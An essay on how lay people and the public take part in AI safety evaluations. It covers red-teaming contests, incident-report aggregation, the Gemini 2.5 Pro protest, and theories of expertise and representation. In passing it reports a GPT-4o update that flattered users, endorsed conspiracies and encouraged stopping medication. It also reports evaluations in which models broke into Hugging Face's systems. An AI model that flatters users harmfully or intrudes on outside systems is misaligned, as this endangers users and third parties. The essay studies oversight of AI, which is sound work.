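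Participants had more influence here than at the 2023 contest, because they chose which claims to test and how to test them. Their reports led to changes in the model card. Staff reviewing the reports also discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set up more permissively than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer directly. But the panel still decided what counted as a flaw, and the developer had volunteered for the scrutiny.

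Later that year, Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence, one of the 2023 organisers, ran a contest across Asia. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that most red-teaming had focused on Western countries and could miss content that was harmful in other cultures. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Their knowledge of local languages and prejudices mattered both for choosing which harms to test and for measuring them, since an engineer elsewhere might not recognise an insult.

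By 2025 some organisations were trying to turn public views into permanent tests. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, surveys people around the world and runs Weval, a system that converts what they want from AI into evaluations. CIP's *Democracy and AI* says that AI companies and governments adopt these evaluations, but this is CIP's description of its own work, and a company can adopt a test without changing a model in response to the results. In October 2026 CIP published a guest essay about a public benchmark on women, peace and security. The benchmark showed that AI models can provide information on the subject but don't raise it unprompted. People who work on a subject can thus write a test about it, which gives them more influence than the 2023 contestants had.

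### Feedback and oversight

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and on observations at three public events. It concludes that such events let the public judge only systems that companies have already built. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of professional red-teamers, found that companies often bring them in late as well, after the software is finished and occasionally just before release. By then, any serious finding is expensive to act on.

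Publishing a flaw doesn't guarantee a response either. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes developers' public reactions to research on their models' weaknesses as muted and mixed. In one exception, researchers told OpenAI about an attack on ChatGPT and published it 90 days later. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make the attack less likely to work, but only after publication. Since specialists with a detailed paper can struggle to get a flaw fixed, a contestant who reports one strange conversation is unlikely to do better.

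A companion paper to the Singh report, by three of the same researchers, draws on 28 interviews with professional, amateur and educational red-teamers to distinguish "instrumental" feedback, which helps a developer improve a system, from "deliberative" feedback, which helps the public oversee the people who build it. A participant's bad conversation can serve the first purpose as an entry in a data set or part of a measure of how often a model breaks its rules. It can serve the second if it starts a public discussion about what AI should be used for and who should answer for the harm. Adversarial Nibbler was mostly instrumental, Greenwood was mostly deliberative, and the 2023 DEF CON contest was a mixture.

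The paper describes both kinds as valuable, and the distinction helps explain why so many events produced so little visible change. A developer can use instrumental feedback immediately, but it decides which parts to use. A public discussion can raise bigger questions, such as whether a company should build a system at all, but nobody at these events had the authority to act on the answer. The AIDS activists eventually had votes on the committees that chose trials, whereas none of the red-teaming participants had anything similar.

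Some participants doubted that the contest was a fair exchange. A community college student who went to DEF CON worried that companies were getting good publicity for listening to communities while collecting data they valued more than the feedback. The student also thought some people might give this data away without understanding what they had agreed to. The contest gave developers thousands of conversations in return for a few prizes, but the organisers also made the data available to outside researchers.

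Others felt unprepared, including a participant in Greenwood who said that most people in the room were beginners and compared the event to giving "caviar to a baby". The participant wanted organisers to build people's skills gradually before asking them to find faults. Another participant at DEF CON said that many people in their community had never heard of the event. American law doesn't specifically protect people who test models outside official events. A company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use, even if they are testing in good faith.

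### Evaluations built from public reports

All these events involve imagining how a model might go wrong. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed starting with problems people have already had. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product could report a bad experience. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an independent body would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on any it found. A developer could fix the problem directly but might prefer to ignore it, while an independent body would have to use publicity or the law.

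The clearest case so far of the public getting an AI model changed happened without any organised event. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Its own tests had failed to identify that the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users too readily. The model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week.

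But the complaints worked partly because they were easy to share. The flattery affected all kinds of users and often produced funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit, a discussion site, described relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed severe delusions. Those accounts did not draw as quick a response. The problem was harder to fix than a bad update, and each story looked like an individual tragedy. A system that collected such reports might have shown earlier that they had something in common.

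Existing reporting schemes show why someone has to look for patterns across reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which must respond to each customer. VAERS, which collects US reports of possible vaccine side effects, is used to find conditions reported unusually often. Dai and colleagues think the second approach is much more likely to reveal a fault in the system itself. They also cite FairFare, a project that pooled drivers' records to find out how much ride-hailing companies were paying them. It helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation.

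### Separating harm from complaints

A group may send in many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members are more willing to complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to tell the difference. The method is to divide a group's share of the reports by its share of the product's users, then divide by *b*, the largest factor by which the group could plausibly over-report each case of harm compared with the average. This gives a minimum for the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate.

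Suppose a group makes up 10% of users but sends 17.5% of the reports, or 1.75 times its share of users. If its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. If they could be twice as likely to report it, the minimum falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that they face any extra risk. This limit on how much likelier they are to report, *b*, can't be worked out from the reports alone, so somebody has to estimate it from other evidence or assume it.

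The researchers tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They checked 29 groups defined by age and sex each time a new report came in, and required stronger evidence than a single test would need because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. The method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how large an excess it required. The alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Other researchers later confirmed the higher risk to young men.

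This is good evidence that fairly few reports can reveal a real pattern. But the researchers knew in advance which condition to look for, and doctors and manufacturers had to submit some of the reports. An AI company's customers don't have to report anything, and many wouldn't recognise the harm as clearly as a doctor recognises myocarditis.

Social media may help reveal problems that nobody knows to look for. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts into topics, without choosing the topics beforehand, and tracked how often each came up. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or becoming emotionally attached to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected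 the increase by October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update.

They designed the method after the problem had become well known, so we don't yet know whether it can find a new one. Posts also show what people think is worth writing about, which may differ from what they do. An OpenAI study found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Both findings can be right, because a rare use can matter a great deal to the people involved. Reddit's users are also younger and more likely to be male, white and well educated than the population as a whole.

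### Who counts as the public

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an essay published in August 2026 after a conference on public feedback, acknowledges that who counts as the public affects which concerns an evaluation will find. Records of conversations show how people really use a model, but not why they used it or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask about those things in a controlled study, but people may behave less naturally there. Academic studies also typically pay participants up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and nobody is sure how that affects who takes part.

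Opinion polls reach people who don't use AI, though Dai trusts polls only for a rough idea of public opinion. One poll discussed at the conference found that AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. An evaluation based only on users' reports could therefore miss the concerns of many people AI affects. Letting anyone submit a report would include some of these people, but would favour those with the time and confidence to complain.

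### Why dangerous capabilities are mostly missing

Nearly all of this work concerned bias, misinformation or everyday harm. The 2023 contest had a cybersecurity category, and many participants in 2024 tried to get harmful instructions out of OLMo. But these exercises tested whether a model would give a forbidden answer, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation would measure whether the answer would help someone break into a real network or make a weapon.

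The gap has practical causes. A lay person who persuades a model to describe how to grow a dangerous virus usually can't tell whether the instructions would work, and publishing them to find out could be dangerous. Public reports are also a poor way to discover rare catastrophes. Regulators can wait for 34 reports of a heart condition from which most patients recover, but not for 34 biological attacks. A criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to report it, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved. Reports could be more useful for common crimes such as fraud, where a pattern might reveal a threat that evaluators had overlooked.

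### The protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Campaigners have addressed dangerous capabilities more directly by asking companies to keep their promises about testing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers agreed to assess severe risks before releasing their most advanced models, and to be open about how they did so and whether outsiders took part. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and added more detail afterwards.

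PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, accused Google of breaking the agreement. About 60 people protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, on 30 June 2025. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that made a similar complaint. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. But it told *Time* magazine that AISI had received the model only after the public release.

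Google had published the safety report more than two months earlier, so the protest didn't cause its publication. Google announced no change to its testing in response to the protest. The campaign did help establish that AISI hadn't tested the model before the public could use it, which matters because a test after release can't prevent the release. The protesters could make this complaint without knowing how to evaluate a model, just by comparing what Google had promised with what it published and when.

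PauseAI had little other leverage over Google. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the head of its American branch has said its protests are often very small. Later in 2025 Michael Trazzi, another activist, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for a week because he had decided that a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Unlike the AIDS researchers, who needed volunteers, Google can evaluate a model without the protesters' help.

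## What could give non-experts a legitimate say in these evaluations?

Nobody had asked or elected PauseAI's members to give an opinion on Google's testing. They didn't need permission to point out that Google had broken a promise, but a say in how Google tests its models would need more justification. People usually offer one of four reasons: those exposed to a risk deserve a say in it, setting a threshold involves value judgements, lay people know things that specialists don't, and outside scrutiny earns trust. Each reason supports a say in only some of the decisions in a test.

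### Exposure to the risk

Most people think it is wrong to put others in serious danger without asking them. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that communities deserve the right to consent to chemical exposures, guided by the best available science. This argument doesn't require the people at risk to have any expertise. The residents of Diamond, for example, breathed the air from Shell's plant whether or not they understood how a laboratory measured it.

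Refusing to use AI models doesn't protect anyone from an epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help, or from a cyberattack on the local hospital. People exposed to such risks therefore have a claim to help decide which harms evaluators test for, how much danger is acceptable and what the public learns about the results. They have no similar claim over the measurements, because being at risk from a virus doesn't help anyone judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. But they should have a say in the test conditions when the test itself could hurt outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the OpenAI evaluations that ended with models breaking into its systems.

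Giving people a say can't mean giving each of them a veto, because one objector could then block any technology. Too much caution also harms people, since a strict threshold might delay a medicine that researchers could find with AI. AIDS patients faced this kind of delay when they demanded faster access to drugs. The argument from exposure therefore supports hearing from both the people a technology could harm and the people a delay could harm, who may not agree.

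### False alarms and missed dangers

When OpenAI treated Astra as possibly "Critical" because it couldn't rule that out, it chose to risk a false alarm rather than a missed danger. How much risk of a false alarm to accept depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *F* is the harm from restricting a safe one. Restricting the model is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Engineers can help estimate *p*, but they have no special authority on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

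The threshold depends on the base rate as well as on values (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019). The base rate is how common the danger is before anyone runs the test. Imagine a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a model that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so the company can release it. If half of all models are dangerous, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the company should restrict it. The right decision changes even though the test and the values stay the same. Lay people asked only how cautious to be would therefore need an estimate of the base rate to give a useful answer, and for new kinds of AI model even specialists are largely guessing at it.

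MacGillivray (2019) argues that value judgements belong in a structured analysis of the decision, and that scientists shouldn't mix them informally into the risk assessment. Lay people could then see the ratio and dispute it. But as Douglas showed with the rat livers, scientists make some of these judgements long before the final decision. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, depended heavily on which successes it counted as genuine. Evaluators can publish two figures when a single judgement matters that much, but not for every small choice.

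Douglas also limits the role of values. They matter little when an error is almost impossible or would affect nothing outside the research. Wanting a conclusion to be true is never evidence for it. Someone frightened of AI may reasonably ask for a lower threshold, but can't ask evaluators to record a failed attack as a success.

Her argument alone doesn't give the public a say. She holds that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else and so must weigh the consequences of their own mistakes. The conclusion that other people should do the weighing also requires the argument from exposure. That argument is persuasive for AI, because the company that sets the threshold loses money from a false alarm, while people outside it would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. This is a good reason not to leave the threshold to the company, but a government could set it instead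 without involving lay people.

### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that officials found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Lambs lose half their caesium about every 12 days, so on clean grass a lamb at 1,500 would have fallen below the limit in about a week.

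But the grass was still contaminated. The hills are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. Government scientists had expected the soil to trap the caesium, as clay does in the lowlands. In July the government made the ban indefinite. Across the UK the restrictions at first covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, and the last ones ended in 2012.

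The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian farmers about how the scientists had treated them. According to his paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the scientists tested whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, would keep caesium out of the grass. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of bentonite. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition inside a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. They also advised farmers to hold on to their lambs until caesium levels fell, although the farms didn't have enough valley grass to feed the lambs.

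The farmers' knowledge had limits too. They saw what was wrong with the fences but not the error about the soil, which scientists discovered over the next two years while trying to find out why the contamination hadn't fallen.

Farmers had more influence at the end. They had a stake in the outcome, and they and their unions kept asking how long the restrictions would last, which helped get the Food Standards Agency to eventually reconsider the fixed limit. Its consultants calculated that people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted farms would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well below the usual reference level of one. Officials discussed the figures with farmers at a workshop in 2010 and held a public consultation before they lifted the restrictions.

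AI evaluators could use this kind of knowledge about everyday harms. Bank clerks who deal with fraud victims know which stories people fall for. Hospital technicians know which old computers they can't update, and the simulated network in AISI's Zero Energy test had no neglected machines or careless users. Such workers could help evaluators choose which harms to test for, design the test conditions and measure harm to ordinary users. They could help much less with pathogen design, because living through an epidemic doesn't teach anyone how to make a virus. A nurse could help evaluators judge how bad a missed danger would be, by telling them how quickly an outbreak would overwhelm a ward, but couldn't tell them whether a model's instructions were correct.

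### Scrutiny and trust

The Cumbrian farmers had an older reason to doubt official reassurance. Their farms were near the Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly called Windscale, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much of the same area. Farmers had to pour away milk for weeks, and the authorities hid the full story for about thirty years. Many farmers therefore suspected that some of the caesium in 1986 came from Sellafield. Wynne argues that people judge scientific advice partly by how the institution behind it has behaved, and that this is rational.

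Some scientists did win the farmers' trust. Nisbet describes researchers from a nearby institute who talked plainly and admitted what they didn't know. Farmers also helped the teams that measured their sheep and discussed the results with them. In 1989, officials measured more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses and found none above the limit. A single carcass above the limit would have exposed a failure, so the result gave farmers and shoppers a reason for confidence. The central ministry, which was more remote and slow to admit mistakes, never regained the farmers' trust.

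For AI, this argument mainly supports access and disclosure. Outsiders should be able to see enough of a test to find faults in it, and to report them. The argument gives them no particular claim to set the threshold. It is also the easiest of the four arguments to abuse, because a company that only wants to look trustworthy can invite the public to an event without changing anything.

Outside specialists could do much of this checking without lay people. The argument for lay scrutiny is that specialists tend to share blind spots. Jasanoff, in *The Essential Parallel Between Science and Democracy*, points to studies showing that complacent experts ignored early warnings of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the 9/11 attacks and the financial crisis. She wants strong outside voices to question experts. But the people who warned against launching Challenger were engineers, so the disaster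 is at least as good an argument for protecting specialists who disagree with their managers.

### Lippmann and Dewey

Long before AI, Americans were arguing about how much citizens can judge. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that they could judge little. He thought modern life had become too complicated for voters to hold an informed opinion on every public question, and admitted that he couldn't either. He had worked on propaganda during the First World War and knew how easily people could be misled. In his view, experts and officials should decide the substance of these questions. The public could judge whether they were following the rules, and could use votes, strikes or boycotts to support people who would enforce the rules or propose better ones.

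AI evaluations strongly support Lippmann's argument. To dispute a result on its merits, a citizen would need to understand the test harness, the computing budget and the ways a model can cheat, and the models change within months. Public opinion might also follow the latest scare or advertisement. Lippmann would still have approved of PauseAI's complaint, because it was about a broken rule.

The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He agreed that experts should carry out the investigations, but thought that experts who never hear from ordinary people wouldn't know what those people need and would end up governing in the interests of a few. In his analogy, the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Citizens therefore need to be able to judge what the findings mean for their common concerns, but they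 don't need to do the research. Dewey thought better information and open discussion would improve their judgment.

His answer works best for harms that people have already felt, such as a chatbot that flatters users who are ill. No one has yet experienced an AI-assisted pandemic, so the public has to rely on specialists' predictions. People can still say how much they would give up to avoid one.

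The AIDS activists' experience supports both men. Harrington and others learned enough to change trials, as Dewey would have hoped. But few people with HIV had the time or education to do the same, and those who did had their own lives at stake.

### Collins and Evans on expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make the fullest modern case for limiting lay involvement. They accept that people without credentials can have real expertise, but they worry that if everyone counts as an expert, there is no reason to stop anyone from deciding technical questions. They would let only people with relevant experience make technical judgements, whether or not they have a degree.

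By this standard the Cumbrian farmers were specialists in hill sheep. Collins and Evans dislike the term "lay expert" and would call them experts. To show that expertise differs from having a stake, they imagine that London financiers had bought the farms shortly before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had a right to be heard about their losses, but only the farmers would have known how the sheep behaved. People with a stake can vote, answer a survey or send a lawyer, but experts have to use their skill themselves.

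Collins and Evans also distinguish between knowing enough to contribute to a field and knowing enough to discuss it with the people who work in it. The farmers could contribute but couldn't talk to the scientists in terms the scientists would accept. Collins and Evans suggest that someone who understood both sides could have translated.

Two crash tests in 1984 show what they fear. Britain's state electricity company crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel. Television viewers saw the flask survive, and the company's chairman said that anyone still unconvinced would never be convinced. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which could have made the damage worse if left in place. In California that December, American agencies crashed an airliner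 carrying fuel designed to reduce fires. Viewers saw the plane burn, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists replied that the crash had been more violent than planned, that some passengers could have escaped, and that much of the fuel hadn't burned.

A film of an AI model breaking into a company's network could mislead people in the same way. Someone who watched the Zero Energy runs wouldn't have known that the models had extra access or that there was no security team.

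But Collins and Evans also give scientists no special authority outside their specialism, so an AI engineer is a member of the public on questions of virology. A self-taught hacker with no degree or job in security, however, would have the right to judge a cyber evaluation. And since the acceptable level of risk is partly a political question, under their theory an AI company's staff have no more right to settle it than anyone else.

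Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, replies that he claims only that every citizen is qualified to help decide which questions matter, not that every citizen can settle specialist facts. In his view, officials who treat nuclear power or genetically modified crops purely as questions of safety dismiss people's other concerns, such as who controls the technology and what it is for. They then assume that anyone who still objects must be ignorant of the science. Dai describes a similar assumption about opposition to AI. In national polls, Americans liked the idea of new data centres no better than new nuclear or coal plants, but people in San Francisco tended to blame the opposition on misinformation.

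The dispute became more bitter over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In the 1990s some British parents noticed signs of autism soon after their children had the injection and blamed the vaccine. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, point out that autism had not detectably increased in countries that adopted the vaccine. They accuse colleagues, including Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, of supporting the parents' revolt, and link that revolt to later measles epidemics. Their evidence about Wynne is mostly their own record of academic meetings. According to Evans's notes, Wynne said in 2008 that the parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others had unreasonably dismissed them. Saying this isn't the same as claiming the vaccine caused autism. Jasanoff (2020), in *No Funeral Bells*, rejects the broader charge that research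 like hers and Wynne's has fed distrust of science.

In the MMR case, parents were entitled to ask whether the vaccine was safe, but one family's experience wasn't enough to settle the question. Similarly, someone whose relative became deluded after long conversations with a chatbot is entitled to ask whether it is safe, but answering that takes more evidence than a single case.

Handing the question to a specialist risks leaving parts of it out. In Flint, Michigan, an engineer who specialised in lead confirmed residents' complaints about their water, and the city went back to its old supply. Shobita Parthasarathy, a critic of Collins and Evans, argues that by focusing on lead, the engineer missed other problems, including Legionnaires' disease. Collins and colleagues reply that a better translator would have dealt with all the complaints. That may be so, but residents need a way to object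 when a translator leaves out part of their complaint.

Collins and Evans are right that specialists should decide whether a model's virus instructions would work, but Wynne is also right that specialists shouldn't be the only people to decide that viruses are what matters. In 2002 Collins and Evans themselves wrote that the most pressing practical problem was still credentialed experts who made pronouncements in secret. Their point applies more to AI evaluations, where lay people have almost no role, than to the cases they studied.

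### Who could speak for people affected by AI

HIV activists could say whom they spoke for, though they quarrelled among themselves about it. The people who might join a trial were a limited group, and they could refuse to enrol if they disliked what the activists had negotiated. AI affects almost everyone, including people in countries with no AI developers, so nobody can claim to speak for those affected in the same way. The main candidates for representing them differ in how they get the role and how they could lose it.

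| Who speaks | How they get the role | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selected campaigners | They volunteer | Only their own group |
| Elected officials | Voters choose them | Voters, at the next election |
| A randomly chosen panel | A lottery picks them | Usually only the body that set up the panel |
| Directly affected groups | They organise, and some elect leaders | Members, if the group holds elections |

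Campaigners often notice a problem first because they care about it most, but for the same reason their views may be unusual. The public can ignore them while they are only arguing, but if they have a vote, it matters a great deal that the public can't replace them.

Elected officials have the best claim to decide on risks that threaten a whole country. Voters can remove them, but only every few years and on the basis of everything else the officials have done. Few people would change their vote over a threshold in an AI evaluation. A pandemic would also cross borders, and someone in Kenya has no vote in the country where the developer is based.

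A randomly selected panel can resemble the population more closely than a parliament does if it is large enough. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), while a panel of 100 has about a 0.6% chance. But many people turn down the invitation, and those who accept may be more interested in the subject or have more free time. Panel members are harder to influence because they don't have to please donors or win re-election, but this also means they answer to nobody. Whoever sets up the panel can still steer it by choosing the question and the speakers.

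Directly affected groups are easier to identify for a particular threat than for AI in general. If evaluators are testing attacks on hospitals, patients and hospital staff have a stronger claim to a say than most people. Groups with elected leaders can answer to their members. They can also achieve more than individuals can, and in Cumbria the farmers' union won compensation that individual farmers would have struggled to get. But a group can come to depend on a company's money, as many patient organisations do.

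The best representative therefore depends on the harm. For fraud or attacks on hospitals, organisations of the people affected have relevant knowledge and a stake in the outcome. For a pandemic, which threatens everyone but which hardly anyone knows much about, elected officials have the strongest claim to set the threshold. A large random panel could tell them how informed citizens would weigh the risks. Campaigners should be able to put their case to the officials or the panel without having a vote.

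### Conditions for a legitimate say

A lay role in an AI evaluation is legitimate if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The decision depends on values or on something the participants know from experience. An arrangement fails if they can vote on whether an attack worked or whether laboratory instructions are correct.
2. They take part before the decision, and whoever makes it must follow their advice or publish reasons for rejecting it. The 2023 DEF CON contest fails because the organisers had already chosen the harms and no company had to respond.
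3. They first learn how often the test misses real dangers, how common specialists think the danger is, and where the specialists disagree. The developer doesn't choose everyone who briefs them. The televised train crash fails.
4. They can say whom they represent, and either those people chose them or a lottery drew them from that population. PauseAI fails, though it can still give evidence.
5. Someone other than the developer can replace them under published rules, and the developer can't dismiss them or cut their funding because it dislikes their views.
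6. The public can see the decision and the reasons for it. If some details have to stay secret, an independent person sees them and can say publicly whether the secrecy is justified.

The AIDS activists who joined the federal trial committees had real votes and understood the evidence, but they would have trouble meeting the fourth condition because most people with HIV had no part in choosing them. They still improved the trials, so an arrangement can fail a condition and do some good. It is also fair to apply the fourth and fifth conditions to whoever sets the thresholds now. At OpenAI, the company itself sets them, and the people at risk didn't choose it and can't replace it.

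## How could non-experts take part in practice?

HIV activists, refinery neighbours and radiation volunteers all influenced officials before anyone gave them a formal role. These groups had kinds of leverage that people worried about AI mostly lack, so people worried about AI would need some other way to influence AI evaluations.

### Leverage and its substitutes

AIDS researchers couldn't run a trial if patients refused to join, but AI evaluators need ordinary people only for uplift studies, and they can pay someone else if a beginner declines. Residents of Norco could smell a leak before anyone measured it. People can't sense a model getting better at virology, and the first sign outside the laboratory might be an attack. Volunteers in Japan could buy a Geiger counter for a few hundred dollars and compare their readings with the government's. A run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost less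 than a Geiger counter, but the public has no access to the network or to a model with its cyber safeguards switched off.

Laws could replace some of this leverage. If a company had to consult outsiders before it set a threshold, it would need them, as AIDS researchers needed volunteers. Incident reports could alert people to some dangers, as smells alerted the neighbours of chemical plants, and guaranteed access to models could make up for the lack of a cheap instrument. But a new government can undo these protections, as the plants' neighbours found when the Trump administration exempted many plants from monitoring. AIDS patients' leverage was more secure because they could refuse to join a trial whoever was in office.

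In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (September 2026), Gaikwad argues that goodwill won't bring outsiders in. Automated red-teaming now finds more faults than people do when testing for a fixed list of harms, but it can't identify harms missing from the list. Gaikwad therefore wants anyone who releases a standard test to state which languages, countries and uses it covers, and wants a recurring budget for evaluators outside the West. The proposal is based on the FDA's 1993 guideline on women in drug trials, which Gaikwad credits with making inclusion a standing expectation. That guideline didn't require companies to include women in every trial, so an AI rule would need to be firmer.

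Gaikwad's other precedent is cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged security systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty equipment, careless installation and tricks played on staff. Researchers from other fields later discovered other kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a computer takes to use it. These people were outsiders to cryptography but still specialists, so the case is better evidence for involving a wider range of experts than for involving lay people.

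Four arrangements could give non-experts a part in AI evaluations:

| Arrangement | What lay people could do | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seats on an evaluation committee | Vote on each test plan | Training and members' time | Specialists outvote them or win them over |
| A citizens' panel | Set or recommend a threshold | Staff, witnesses and members' pay | The organiser frames the question, or the company ignores the answer |
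| Independent measurement with legal protection | Choose a test, run it and publish the result | Access to models and computing | Testers measure what is easy, or publish something dangerous |
| Public reporting of incidents | Supply evidence of harm | Staff to read and follow up reports | Rare or hidden harms never appear |

### Seats on committees

Committees that approve research on human subjects already mix scientists and lay people. Barke (2005), in *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research*, notes that thousands of these committees have to weigh uncertain risks against possible benefits. An AI evaluation committee would have to make the same kind of judgement. The HIV activists who won votes on federal trial committees showed that lay members can affect which studies go ahead.

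Lay members would usually be in the minority. Two lay members on a committee of 12 would need five of the ten specialists to side with them to win a vote. They could still ask awkward questions, but they would need to join early, while the plan was easy to change. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) observes that public participation in AI projects typically starts after others have defined the problem and decided what would count as success.

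One medical trial, on how to tell surgical patients about the use of AI in their care, shows how little lay people can change when they are involved late. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports that three people with experience as patients improved the wording of the materials, and a public group helped to interpret the findings. None of them had any authority over the trial's design or the outcomes it measured. Lay members of an AI committee with similar terms could edit the summary of a test but not change its threshold, which the company would already have set.

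Another problem is that long-serving members may come to share the experts' views. Several leading AIDS activists came round to the researchers' view of trials as they learned more, and their critics thought they had switched sides. Short terms would regularly bring in new members, but each would leave at about the time they understood the work. A company can easily offer seats without giving up any control, so it matters a great deal who appoints the members and whether they can vote.

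### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a citizens' panel on a dangerous technology in 1976. Harvard University was planning a laboratory there for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms, often inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Some biologists, including several at Harvard, feared that an altered microbe could escape and spread disease. The NIH had just issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure, and Harvard wanted a P3. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up the citizens' panel, called the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

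The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents as members. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a board of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists and few of them were still undecided. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) lists a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, a university teacher, a homemaker and an engineer. One of the physicians specialized in infectious diseases, so the board wasn't entirely lay. The city's health commissioner, who chaired it at first, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

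The board met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day (2026), and heard 75 hours of testimony. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and safety reports. Its witnesses included NIH officials, famous supporters of the research, laboratory technicians, and campaigners against it. Park and Thacher, who wanted more public control of science, thought the board could challenge Harvard partly because some local scientists openly disagreed with the university. A panel on AI would also need witnesses willing to disagree openly with AI companies, but the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 have said that people there may now be more afraid to disagree.

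The board recommended that P3 research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a complete ban. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that after his proposal failed he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's plan. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made these rules law:

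- P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria, called EK2, that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- Laboratories had to check that the strain was pure and test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies, including the gut, and report any unusual illness to the city.
- Experiments that needed more protection than P3 and EK2 together were forbidden.
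- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories, and each institution's own safety committee had to include an outside community member.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

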